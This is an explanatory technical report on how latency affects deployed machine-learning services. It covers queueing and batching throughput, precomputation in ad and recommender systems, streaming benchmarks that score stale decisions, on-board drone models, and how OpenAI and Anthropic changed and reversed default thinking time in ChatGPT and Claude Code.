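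### How traffic changes latency

The number of requests matters because a busy machine makes them queue. Suppose a machine works on one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and processing times vary widely around an average of S (an exponential distribution). Queueing theory then gives the highest number of requests per second at which the p90 stays within a limit L:

maximum rate = 1/S − ln(10)/L

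With a limit of 60 milliseconds, the second term is about 38 per second. A model that takes 10 milliseconds on average could process 100 requests a second if each arrived just as the previous one finished, but it can accept only about 62 a second within the limit. At 20 milliseconds, the figure falls to 12. At 40 milliseconds, the model can't meet the limit at all, because a tenth of requests would take more than 92 milliseconds even with no queue.

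Doubling the processing time cuts the traffic that one machine can handle by about four-fifths. Real processing times usually vary less than this estimate assumes, and large services can share a queue among many machines, so the reduction is often smaller.

Batching raises throughput because a chip can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many requests. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open language model Qwen3-8B on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Handling one request at a time, the chip produced 140 tokens per second, with a latency of 1.83 seconds per request. With batches of 128, throughput rose 73-fold to 10,230 tokens per second, while latency rose 54% to 2.82 seconds. The chip cost per million tokens fell from $7.96 to $0.11.

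All the requests in that test were ready at the start. In a separate test, Verma sent requests at random times. When the rate rose from 4 to 64 per second, the median wait for the first token grew by a quarter, from 67 to 84 milliseconds, and the p99 grew by more than half, from 80 to 124. Each rate had only 200 requests, so the p99 depends on the slowest two or three.

A live service also has to decide how long to wait for a batch to fill. Pak, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction*, measured this at the online retailer Coupang, where a model predicts which search results a customer will buy. The server holds a request for up to a set time so that others can join it. The table shows the highest throughput, in items per second, that kept the p99 within 50 or 75 milliseconds:

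| Longest wait for a batch | Limit of 50 ms | Limit of 75 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No batching | 4,200 | 4,600 |
| 5 ms | 14,000 | 17,100 |
| 10 ms | 13,600 | 20,100 |
| 15 ms | 13,800 | 19,900 |
| 20 ms | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 30 ms | 5,600 | 9,700 |

Under the 50-millisecond limit, a 5-millisecond wait more than tripled throughput. A 20-millisecond wait gave only half that throughput, probably because it used up two-fifths of the time allowed. The best wait also depends on the limit, and was 10 milliseconds when the limit was 75. With the best wait for each limit, Coupang could handle 44% more items on the same machines under the 75-millisecond limit than under the 50-millisecond one. A team's latency limit therefore affects how many machines it has to buy, and the team can work out what each extra millisecond would save.

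Throughput figures are hard to interpret without the latency limit under which they were measured. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, therefore tests how fast computers run machine-learning models in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all the requests at once. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the result is the highest request rate at which the system still meets a latency limit.

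In the April 2026 round (version 6.0), NVIDIA ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 288 of its chips. According to StorageReview, the system produced 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, so the limit reduced its throughput by 38%. NVIDIA also lists 250,634 tokens per second for an interactive scenario, which requires faster output for each user. That result may come from a smaller system, so the stricter limit may not explain the whole drop.

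The latest round of MLPerf Inference, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. According to Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, the results indicate that better software can still get far more out of existing chips from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. A separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, followed in November. NVIDIA (2026) presents its own results on that benchmark as a measure of how systems cope with AI agents, whose conversation histories grow with every turn.

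### Faster chips and better software

A model that misses the limit on one machine may meet it on another. Google moved Smart Compose from ordinary processors to TPUs, its own chips for neural networks. The first generation cut p90 latency to 16% of its earlier value and raised throughput 13-fold. The second cut p90 latency to 10% and raised throughput 93-fold.

Throughput rose much more than latency fell because the chips also handled more requests at once. The average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Throughput rose roughly 93-fold and latency fell to about a tenth of its earlier value, so about nine times as many requests were in progress as before. OpenAI later used unusually fast chips for its coding model Codex-Spark, which a later section covers.

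If the largest Transformer had sped up as much on TPUs as the model in Google's test, it would have needed less than half the time the small LSTM took on ordinary processors. But it would also have needed more chips to handle the same traffic. The relative times in the table of models were also measured on ordinary processors and might differ on TPUs. Chen and colleagues planned to try a Transformer that looks back only at a fixed number of recent steps, so that each new word would not take longer than the last.

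Moving Coupang's model from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs) at first made it slower, because transferring data to and from the GPUs took too long. The engineers then left input preparation on the ordinary processor and ran only the main network on the GPU, which cut the p99 from 82 milliseconds to 32. If they had gone by the first measurement, they would have rejected GPUs under either limit in the batching table.

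Coupang could then deploy a model that needs eight times as much computation, with little effect on latency. Pak and colleagues scored models offline by how high they ranked the items that customers bought over the following seven days, a metric they had found tracked online behaviour well. The larger network improved that score by 1.5%, and in an A/B test it raised the share of searches that led to a purchase by 1.9%. More training data added 0.6% offline and 0.7% online. In both launches, offline gains came with online gains, unlike in Booking.com's comparisons, though two launches are too few to establish a rule.

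### Running the large model before the request

Some of a model's work doesn't depend on the latest request, so a service can do it in advance. Smart Compose does a little of this by reusing its computation on the subject line and earlier words. It can't prepare whole suggestions ahead of time, because each keystroke changes the text it has to continue. An advertising system can prepare more, because it usually has most of its information about a person by the day before.

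The Russian internet company Yandex has a few hundred milliseconds to score ads before an auction. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict clicks from up to 8,192 of a user's past actions. Processing them all within that time would take too long, so they split the work between two Transformers. The larger, ten-layer model processes the long history ahead of time and stores a summary of 1,024 numbers. When a request arrives, a five-layer model processes only the latest 100 events and combines its result with the stored summary.

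To judge the split, they measured how much each design reduced the prediction error of Yandex's existing system. On search ads, running the full model at request time would have reduced the error by 16.2%. The small model alone reduced it by 5.75%, and the small model with the stored summary reduced it by 11.7%, or 72% of the full model's reduction. On ads across partner websites, the split design achieved 80% of the full model's reduction.

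The summaries are always somewhat old because the production pipeline takes about two days to collect the data and compute them. The engineers therefore left the last two days of history out of the larger model's input during training, so that it would learn under the same conditions. In their tests, using five-day-old summaries reduced the gain by only 0.38 percentage points, while using a six-month-old version of the model reduced it by 3.40 points. Yandex now updates a user's summary whenever that person clicks an ad and everyone else's once a week. For the same effort, retraining the model regularly probably helps more than refreshing the summaries more often.

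In A/B tests, the split system raised revenue by 2.26% on search ads and 0.43% on the partner network. Ovchinnikov and colleagues report that latency did not increase, because the small model runs while the system is already waiting for other calculations.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou went further and kept its model from running during live requests. In *ONELATENT*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a recommender from a 0.8-billion-parameter language model. One version, which writes out its reasoning before recommending anything, took 55.6 seconds for 872 test cases, compared with 3.2 seconds without the reasoning.

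The slower version was also less accurate. Trained on the same material, the model included the user's next item among its 64 guesses in 15.1% of cases with written reasoning and 18.5% without it. OneLatent replaces the written reasoning with three special tokens, which the model learns to use while training on another model's reasoning. It was as fast as the version without reasoning and found the next item in 19.9% of cases. A version about eleven times as large, with 9 billion parameters, reached only 20.1%.

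Even OneLatent was too slow to run on every request at Kuaishou's scale, so the company runs it when a user does something informative, such as clicking on an item. It updates recommendations for the most valuable users first. The recommendations are stored, and a live request only has to look them up. If an update is late, the service uses the previous recommendations. A final step ranks the stored items together with those from Kuaishou's older systems.

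Kuaishou tested the system on ads for local services in September 2026, with 5% of traffic in each group. Over seven days, advertisers' spending rose by 5.2%. Jiang and colleagues also estimate statistically that revenue rose by 9.6%, but they report no margins of error for either number. Kuaishou has since extended the system to all of its traffic for local-services ads.

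## Decisions that go out of date while the model is computing

A late Smart Compose suggestion does little harm, because the writer has already typed past it. Other services keep acting on the model's last answer until a new one arrives. Suppose a call centre uses a model to decide when to pause its call recorder. When a customer starts reading out a card number, the recorder keeps running until the model's next answer takes effect. By then the customer may have finished reading the number, so the recorder pauses too late even though the model's answer was correct for the audio it received.

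### Detecting cars where they are now

An object detector draws boxes around the cars, people and traffic lights in an image. Its standard metric is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the objects, placing the boxes accurately and avoiding false detections. An ordinary test compares the boxes for each video frame with the objects in that same frame, no matter how long the detector took.

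*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) tests detectors for self-driving cars by comparing their latest available boxes with the objects' current positions at every frame, 30 times a second. The most accurate detector needed 700 milliseconds per frame, and its average precision (AP) fell from 38.0 to 6.2 under this test. Its boxes were 0.7 seconds old when they appeared and about 1.4 seconds old when the next ones replaced them. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 7 to 14 metres in that time.

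The usual remedy was to require a detector to finish within 33 milliseconds, before the next frame arrived. One detector that met this limit scored only 6.0, because it worked on heavily shrunken images and missed nearly all the small objects. The best choice was the detector Mask R-CNN running on half-size images, which took 57 milliseconds and scored 12.0. A one-frame limit would have ruled it out, and Li and colleagues argue that such limits are too strict.

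They also found that a detector could do better by sometimes waiting for the next frame. Mask R-CNN took about 1.7 frame intervals to process a frame. If it starts on frame 0, it finishes at time 1.7, when frame 1 is the newest available. It could then process frame 1 immediately and finish at 3.4, or wait for frame 2 and finish at 3.7. Either result would be ready for the next check at time 4, but the result from waiting would be one frame fresher. Waiting in such cases raised AP from 12.0 to 13.0.

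Predicting motion helped more, raising the AP to 16.7. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, estimated each object's speed from its earlier boxes and moved the box to where the object should be now. The best detector also depended on how the rest of the system handled the delay. Once the filter made up for some of it, the best choice was a slower version of Mask R-CNN that used larger images, took 93 milliseconds and scored 17.8.

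Faster detectors later changed the problem again. *StreamYOLO* (2022) points out that if a detector always finishes within one frame interval, its result is always compared with the next frame, so more speed brings no benefit. The remaining task is to predict that next frame. Not every vehicle has the hardware to run detectors this fast, and *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treats limited onboard computing power as a constraint.

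### How StreamDecisionBench measures time

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It has eight scenarios in four families: debugging software, guiding a worker at an assembly station, handling a support call, and controlling a presenter's slides by voice. Each scenario has 60 successive states. Each state contains the evidence so far and the rules for deciding, and a program applies those rules to find the right decision. The right decision changes 177 times across the eight scenarios.

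In one support call, the agent is supposed to return to a customer who has been on hold for four time steps. The hold starts at step 29, so the right decision changes from "wait" to "return" at step 33. At step 29 the agent remarks that the customer has waited long enough, but under the rules this remark isn't evidence. One fast model answered "return" from step 29 on. Three slower models correctly answered "wait" until step 33, but each answer took about two seconds to arrive.

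A decision is in force from the moment it arrives until a newer one replaces it. An answer about an older state never replaces an answer about a newer one, and the time before the first answer counts as wrong. In-force accuracy is the share of time with the right decision in force:

A = (1/T) · ∫ 1(d(t) = y(t)) dt

Here d(t) is the decision in force at time t, y(t) is the right decision at that time, and T is the length of the scenario.

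This share depends on how fast the states follow one another. Lin and Wang recorded the models with a new state every 2 seconds, then recalculated the results for intervals Δ from 0.5 to 8 seconds, keeping the same answers and response times. Their main score, called time-weighted accuracy here, averages the results over that range:

time-weighted accuracy = (1/ln 16) · ∫ A(Δ) dΔ/Δ, from Δ = 0.5 to Δ = 8

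Dividing by Δ gives each doubling of the interval the same weight, so the range from 0.5 to 1 second counts for a quarter of the score, as does the range from 4 to 8 seconds. Lin and Wang average the score within each family of scenarios and then across the four families.

### A small example

Suppose the right decision changes every 4 seconds, and Model A is always right but takes 2 seconds to answer. After each change, the service keeps acting on the old decision for 2 seconds, so it acts on the right one 50% of the time.

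Model B takes 0.2 seconds to answer, and 90% of its answers are right. Its latest answer is up to date for 3.8 of every 4 seconds, or 95% of the time. If every stale answer counts as wrong, the model is correct 0.95 · 0.90 = 85.5% of the time.

In general, a model with accuracy a and response time L has a correct decision in force for a share

a · (1 − L/D)

of the time, where D is the time between changes and is longer than L. Setting the two models' shares equal gives D = 18.2 seconds. If the right decision changes less often than that, Model A is the better choice.

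### Accurate models that were usually late

The table shows six of the settings Lin and Wang tested. "Low" and "none" describe how much a model reasons before answering. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among listed options instead of writing text. Untimed accuracy ignores delay. The next columns give the median response time and the in-force accuracy when a new state arrives every 1, 2 or 4 seconds.

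| Model | Untimed accuracy | Median response | Every 1 s | Every 2 s | Every 4 s | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 99.9% | 2.35 s | 23.2% | 52.1% | 75.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 95.8% | 2.13 s | 28.3% | 55.9% | 75.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 89.9% | 2.44 s | 23.3% | 47.9% | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 81.9% | 1.36 s | 41.4% | 61.3% | 71.5% | 55.5% |
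| Jev | 62.4% | 0.23 s | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 43.5% | 1.31 s | 24.4% | 33.5% | 38.4% | 30.9% |

Astra made almost no mistakes, but its time-weighted accuracy was only 49.5%. For 47.4% of the weighted time, it had a decision in force that had been right but was out of date. Jev was wrong on more than a third of the states, but it lost only 3.9 points and finished 9 points ahead of Astra. It had out-of-date decisions in force for only 3.7% of the weighted time, and decisions that were wrong for the current state for 35.1%.

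The formula above explains most of Astra's loss. With a new state every 2 seconds, a scenario lasts 120 seconds and has about 23 stretches in which the right decision stays the same. Astra took 2.5 seconds on average to respond. Losing that much time in each stretch leaves about 52% of the scenario, and the measured figure was 52.1%.

Turning off reasoning raised one model's time-weighted accuracy and lowered another's. Terra became 0.77 seconds faster and lost 14 points of untimed accuracy, but its time-weighted accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. Luna became 1.13 seconds faster but lost 46 points of untimed accuracy, and its time-weighted accuracy fell from 45.5% to 30.9%.

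The averages also don't show how results differed between tasks. In software debugging, Jev scored 38.8%, while Terra with low reasoning scored 51.9%. Jev led the other five settings in the remaining three task families. All the scenarios are synthetic, and Lin and Wang measured response times from one computer over one network connection, so a team elsewhere could see different delays from the same models.

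### Letting a slow model correct a fast one

A service can also send each state to two models, act on the fast answer at once, and let the slow answer correct it. This differs from handing only the uncertain cases to a stronger model, which a later section covers. Lin and Wang simulated such pairs by combining their recordings. The table gives time-weighted accuracy for five of them:

| Fast model | Alone | Slow model | Alone | Pair |
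|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 63.4% | GPT-6 Astra, low | 49.5% | 69.5% |
| Kev-27B | 62.1% | GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| Jev | 58.5% | GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| DJev | 20.9% | GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Kev-4B | 21.2% | GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 55.5% | 43.8% |

The first pair did better than any single model in the study, but its current decision was wrong almost a third of the time. The last two pairs did worse than Terra alone, because a quick wrong answer often replaced an earlier decision that was still right.

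The results also depend on when a slow answer may replace a fast one. In these pairs, a slow answer could replace the current fast answer only if the fast one was about the same state or an older one. Without that rule, late corrections can bring back old decisions. In one scenario, Jev correctly switched a video clip from "pause" to "play", but a tenth of a second later Terra's answer about the previous state arrived and switched it back for two seconds. With a new state every second, Jev paired with the low-reasoning version of Terra scored 49.4% when late answers could overwrite newer ones. With the rule, the pair scored 56.7%, the same as Jev alone, because few corrections arrived in time.

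Running both models costs more, and they might slow each other down, an effect the simulation doesn't measure. At list prices, a new decision from Astra every 2 seconds would cost about $60 an hour, compared with about 28 cents for Jev. For some services, six points of time-weighted accuracy won't justify adding Astra.

The fast model can also use the slow model's unfinished reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games that keep moving while the model thinks. It measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on hardware. On its own, a slow planning model's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the time per move was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. A fast model on its own coped with the time limits, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

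Wen and colleagues' combined system, AgileThinker, runs both models at once and shows the fast model the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as difficulty rose. It also beat both single models when time was measured in real time instead of token counts, though each move in that test lasted six minutes.

A single model may be enough if it is trained under time pressure. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. They added each new game state to the model's input as it reasoned, and gradually shortened the time per move. With only 50 tokens per move in Snake, the trained model earned a reward of 0.85 on the kinds of tasks it had practised. A copy trained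 on a version of the game that paused for each move earned 0.02.

Schneider and colleagues' model also outperformed AgileThinker, but they built their version of AgileThinker from the copy of their model trained without time pressure. Wen and colleagues had used much larger models for theirs. The result is good evidence for training under time pressure, but it doesn't show that one model is generally better than two.

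Voice assistants can use a similar division of work. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, had a model give a short spoken reply while it continued to reason about a fuller one. In a pilot with ten maths problems, this cut the time to first response by about two-thirds. The user still waits for the full answer, so the time to first response measures only part of the delay.

### Decisions on a drone's own computer

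A drone that can't rely on a network connection has to run its model on board, where computing power is limited. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) tested small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about missions. One question describes a search flight in a crosswind that is stronger at higher altitudes, and asks which of seven actions would keep the flight safe and efficient. The model would make these mission decisions only occasionally, while a separate computer keeps the drone stable.

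They first ran 24 model configurations on a Mac. The four that chose among listed options, as Jev does, were strong for their size. H2O Lightning 4B was the most accurate, at 77.65%, with a median time of 1.02 seconds. GLiDE 0.8B got 73.15% in 0.25 seconds. The best model that wrote its answer as text got 70.20% in 0.75 seconds.

Michelson and colleagues then moved some of the models to a Qualcomm RB3 Gen 2, a small development board for robots:

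| Model | Accuracy on Mac | Accuracy on board | Time on Mac | Time on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O Lightning 4B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.97 s | 16.8 s |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 0.53 s | 6.3 s |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 0.31 s | 4.0 s |

Accuracy hardly changed, but each decision took 12 to 17 times as long, which could change which model to choose. By the formula from the small example, H2O is a better choice than LFM2 on the Mac if the right decision changes less often than about once every 5 seconds. On the board, it is better if the right decision changes less often than about once every 90 seconds, assuming that H2O keeps its 77.65% accuracy there.

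Individual answers also changed even though overall accuracy stayed the same. LFM2 gave different answers to 224 of 1,999 questions when it moved to the board. H2O's probabilities shifted by more than 0.01 on 32 of its 100 questions, and by as much as 0.17 on one. A threshold chosen on the Mac might therefore lead to different actions on the drone.

Three of the four models that chose among options produced no answers on the board. Its software couldn't prepare GLiDE 0.4B to run on the board's graphics chip. The conversion software didn't support an operation in GLiDE 0.8B. Converting Liquid d1 shifted some of its probabilities by slightly more than the limit the researchers had set in advance. A different board or conversion method might avoid these problems, but a team can't count on a model until it has run that model on the intended computer.

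The study doesn't show that any of these models could direct a real flight. Its questions describe each situation in text, while a drone would have to work from noisy sensors. The researchers didn't test the models under deadlines or on flights where one decision affects the next. They don't report energy use, and H2O's results on the board come from only 100 questions.

### When time belongs in the score

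Including time in the score makes sense when a decision stays in use, a later answer can replace it, and the harm grows steadily the longer the decision is wrong. The car detectors meet these conditions. A slightly late bounding box can still be useful, and a time limit of one frame would have ruled out the best detector.

A separate hard limit on delay is better when a late answer is useless, as with Smart Compose, or when the service can act only once. Lin and Wang note that one-time actions, such as submitting a payment, need a different kind of test. Their score also gives every second the same weight, so two seconds of showing the wrong slide count as much as two seconds of recording a card number, though recording the card number is far more serious. A team can use both the limit and the score by rejecting models that exceed its longest acceptable delay and ranking the rest by time-weighted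 accuracy.

Any score of this kind also depends on an assumed rate of change. Jev beat Astra in the main results because half of the score came from intervals shorter than 2 seconds. Weighting every second from 0.5 to 8 equally makes long intervals count for more, and Astra then leads by 67.9% to 60.3%. Lin and Wang also estimated in-force accuracy for different numbers of changes in a two-minute scenario. With 5 changes, Astra would be right 87.4% of the time and Jev 61.6%. With 40 changes, Astra would drop to 24.6% and Jev to 57.0%.

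Lin and Wang chose their range to cover conditions four times faster and four times slower than their recordings, and did not take it from real services. A team should therefore use its own logs to count how often the right decision changes. The decision can change much less often than new data arrives. In the benchmark, fewer than half of the new states changed it.

The benchmark also fixes all its events in advance, so it can't capture how a bad decision makes the next situation worse. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in the fighting game Street Fighter, where every move affects what happens next. Using smaller models or storing their parameters less precisely made decisions faster but less accurate. As speed increased, the win rate rose at first, then fell once the models made too many mistakes.

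Kang and colleagues found that faster models got better prices in simulated trading, but small models often misread the market, and their bad trades cancelled out the benefit of speed. In Street Fighter, however, small models could win with simple moves as long as they reacted quickly.

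## How long ChatGPT and Claude Code should think by default

Unlike a Smart Compose suggestion, a chatbot's answer usually has no natural deadline. The user may be glad to wait a minute for a better answer, or may close the app after ten seconds. The company that runs the chatbot still has to set a default for how long the model thinks. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed this default and later reversed the change. OpenAI went back to faster answers after four months, and Anthropic went back to slower ones after five weeks.

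### Why better answers take longer

A reasoning model writes out steps towards an answer before giving it. This lets it try one approach, find a mistake and switch to another. It also takes time, because the model produces its tokens one after another:

thinking time = reasoning tokens / tokens per second

Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, did better on *Humanity's First Exam* with about 6,600 reasoning tokens per answer than with 29. At 140 tokens per second, the speed Verma measured for a small model handling one request at a time, 29 tokens would take 0.2 seconds to generate and 6,600 would take 47 seconds.

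Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) says that output generally improves the longer a model thinks. Longer thinking doesn't help every model, though, as Gemini 4 Neon and Kuaishou's recommender showed.

Whether the improvement is worth the wait depends on what a mistake costs. Let ΔL be the extra waiting time, Δe the reduction in the share of wrong answers, and C the time that a wrong answer costs the user. Longer thinking saves the user time on average if

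ΔL < Δe · C

Suppose an extra minute of thinking lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%. The wait is worthwhile if a wrong answer wastes more than 20 minutes. A programmer can easily lose that much time to a bug that turns up a week later, but someone who wanted the name of an actor loses less time because they can see that the answer is wrong and ask again. This calculation counts a minute of waiting as a minute lost, which overstates the loss for people who do something else in the meantime and understates it for people who give up.

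### The ChatGPT router

A router is a program that reads each question and picks the model to answer it. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, together with its model GPT-5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the new version as a single system that switches automatically between fast answers and longer reasoning. Until then, people had to choose a reasoning model themselves. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

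A router can mistakenly send a hard question to the fast model, which answers badly, or an easy question to the slow one, which wastes the user's time. Early users complained that ChatGPT's router was inconsistent. "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken," the startup founder Anand Chowdhary told Fortune (2025). OpenAI said soon after the launch that it had fixed faulty routing.

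Even a router that chooses longer thinking only when it improves the answer makes some waits much longer. Suppose it answers 90% of questions in 3 seconds and spends a minute on the other 10%. The median wait is still 3 seconds, but the mean is 8.7 seconds and the p95 is a minute. Someone who asks ten questions a day has a 65% chance of at least one long wait.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Their questions now went to the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

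In its release notes, OpenAI gave the reason as "to maximize choice". It also told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed person familiar with the matter gave WIRED a different explanation, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. This person said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

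That explanation is plausible, but the reported claim doesn't include the size of the loss or how OpenAI measured it. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because GPT-5 replaced the previous default model on the day the router arrived, and many people disliked GPT-5's manner. Within eight days, OpenAI had brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5's tone warmer. Measuring how many users left because of the waiting would require randomly assigning people to two versions of ChatGPT that differed only in whether they had the router.

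Cost was also a reason to prefer the fast model. Reasoning tokens take up chip time as well as the user's time, and the router had increased reasoning use at least sevenfold among free users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change mainly as a way to save money. Speed and cost both favoured the change, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. Plus and Pro users kept the router, but that doesn't settle the question either. Their subscriptions helped pay for the extra computing, and they may also have asked harder questions and been more willing to wait.

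The Decoder and Gizmodo both criticized the change for ending a safety feature, because the router had sent conversations with people in distress to reasoning models. But OpenAI had begun sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant in October so that people would get help sooner. It had trained Instant to handle them and, by OpenAI's own assessment, Instant did so as well as the reasoning model. If that assessment was right, the faster default did not give these users worse responses.

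### ChatGPT's default since the reversal

OpenAI has kept the fast default for free users and has since extended it to most paying customers. The release notes record these changes to how long ChatGPT thinks, starting with one made while the router was still running for everyone:

| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Shorter default thinking time when a user selects reasoning | Plus, Pro, Business |
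| December 11, 2025 | No more automatic switching to reasoning | Free, Go |
| January 10 and February 3, 2026 | Standard thinking time cut twice | Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default, with a Think button to follow | Free, Go |
| September 14, 2026 | No more automatic switching to reasoning | Plus, Pro |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 can start its answer while still thinking | Paid plans first, then Free and Go |

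OpenAI made the September 2025 change after users complained that answers took too long. It said it made the first cut of 2026 because it had observed a preference for faster responses, and it cited tests for the second. It published no data to support either explanation. The January change also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so for 25 days people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it.

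Business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically, through a setting described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Most other people now have to ask for it. When applying the rule above, users know how serious a mistake would be for them and how long they can wait, while a router has to guess both from the question. But the service can better judge how much the answer would improve with more thinking, which users have to guess.

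People may never touch a manual control, as free users showed before the router arrived. The Decoder argues that most people don't know ChatGPT contains different models, and that OpenAI should have taught them when to wait instead of removing the router. It also criticizes an "Answer now" button that cuts the model's thinking short, since anyone who wants a good answer should leave it alone. But the button lets people stop waiting when they know a rough answer is enough, which is information a router lacks.

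Better models have also reduced the accuracy lost by answering quickly by default. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers containing a factual error were about 62% less common with Luna, the small model for free users, and 68% less common with Sol, the larger one for subscribers, than with GPT-5.5 Instant. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 of 100 answers, Luna would make them in about 4 and Sol in about 3. In the same update, OpenAI started using Sol for both quick and slow answers in Plus and Pro, so that choosing more thinking no longer felt like switching to a model with a different manner.

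GPT-6 starts answering before it has finished thinking, which reduces the delay without giving up the reasoning. The voice assistant that Li and Shi tested worked in a similar way. The risk is that the user reads the first part of the answer and leaves before it turns out to be wrong.

From December 2026, usage limits will give subscribers another reason to choose fast answers. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, will share one usage allowance measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Instant chat won't count towards it, while more advanced models and more complex tasks will generally use more of it. Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI had not disclosed how large the allowance would be. A subscriber who turns up the thinking may therefore wait longer for answers and have less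 of the allowance left for other work.

### Claude Code and the opposite reversal

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. An effort setting controls how much the model thinks, and users can change it with a typed command. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

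In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less latency on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more work before reaching their usage limits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium effort the default and explained why in a message inside the product.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first added a startup notice and a visible effort selector to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 it reversed the decision, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. By late April the default was high for most models and one level higher for the new Opus 4.7.

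A slight loss of quality can matter more in programming than in chat. Suppose high effort takes three minutes longer and lowers the share of failed tasks from 22% to 18%. By the rule above, high effort saves time if a failure takes more than 75 minutes to deal with. A mistake that immediately breaks a test takes less time than that, but one that reaches customers can take far more. Programmers can also do other work while the agent runs, so they may not lose the full three minutes.

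The evidence against the medium default is weaker than Anthropic's verdict suggests, for two reasons. First, most users kept the setting even after the company had made the alternative more visible. They may have been satisfied with it, but people tend to keep whatever default they get, and most would probably have stayed on high if Anthropic hadn't changed the default. Second, the complaints came from people who noticed a difference and reported it, and they may use the product more heavily than others or work on harder problems.

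A bug that Anthropic introduced on March 26 also made Claude Code worse. The agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. To speed up the return to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the engineers meant to remove the old reasoning once, but the bug caused it to be removed again at every later turn.

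In affected sessions, Claude Code became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Because the reasoning was missing, new requests also no longer matched the stored copies, so the system had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. The change was meant to save time and money, but it probably made these users' sessions slower and more expensive.

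The medium default lasted 34 days, and the fault was present for the last 12. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, so the fault can't explain the first ones. But it may well have added to the later feedback that led Anthropic to restore high effort, because engineers didn't fix it until April 10, three days after the reversal. If Anthropic had randomly assigned new users to medium or high effort, the fault would have affected both groups. Anthropic could then have isolated the effect of the default by comparing how often people in each group redid the agent's work or stopped using it.

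Neither problem would have shown up in a benchmark of Opus 4.6 run through the API, because only the software around the model had changed and the API kept working as before.

### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

A few days after fixing the fault, Anthropic made Claude Code worse again by trying to shorten its output. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens, so the company added an instruction to the hidden text that Claude Code sends with every request. The instruction was to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more detail.

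The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the hidden text one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

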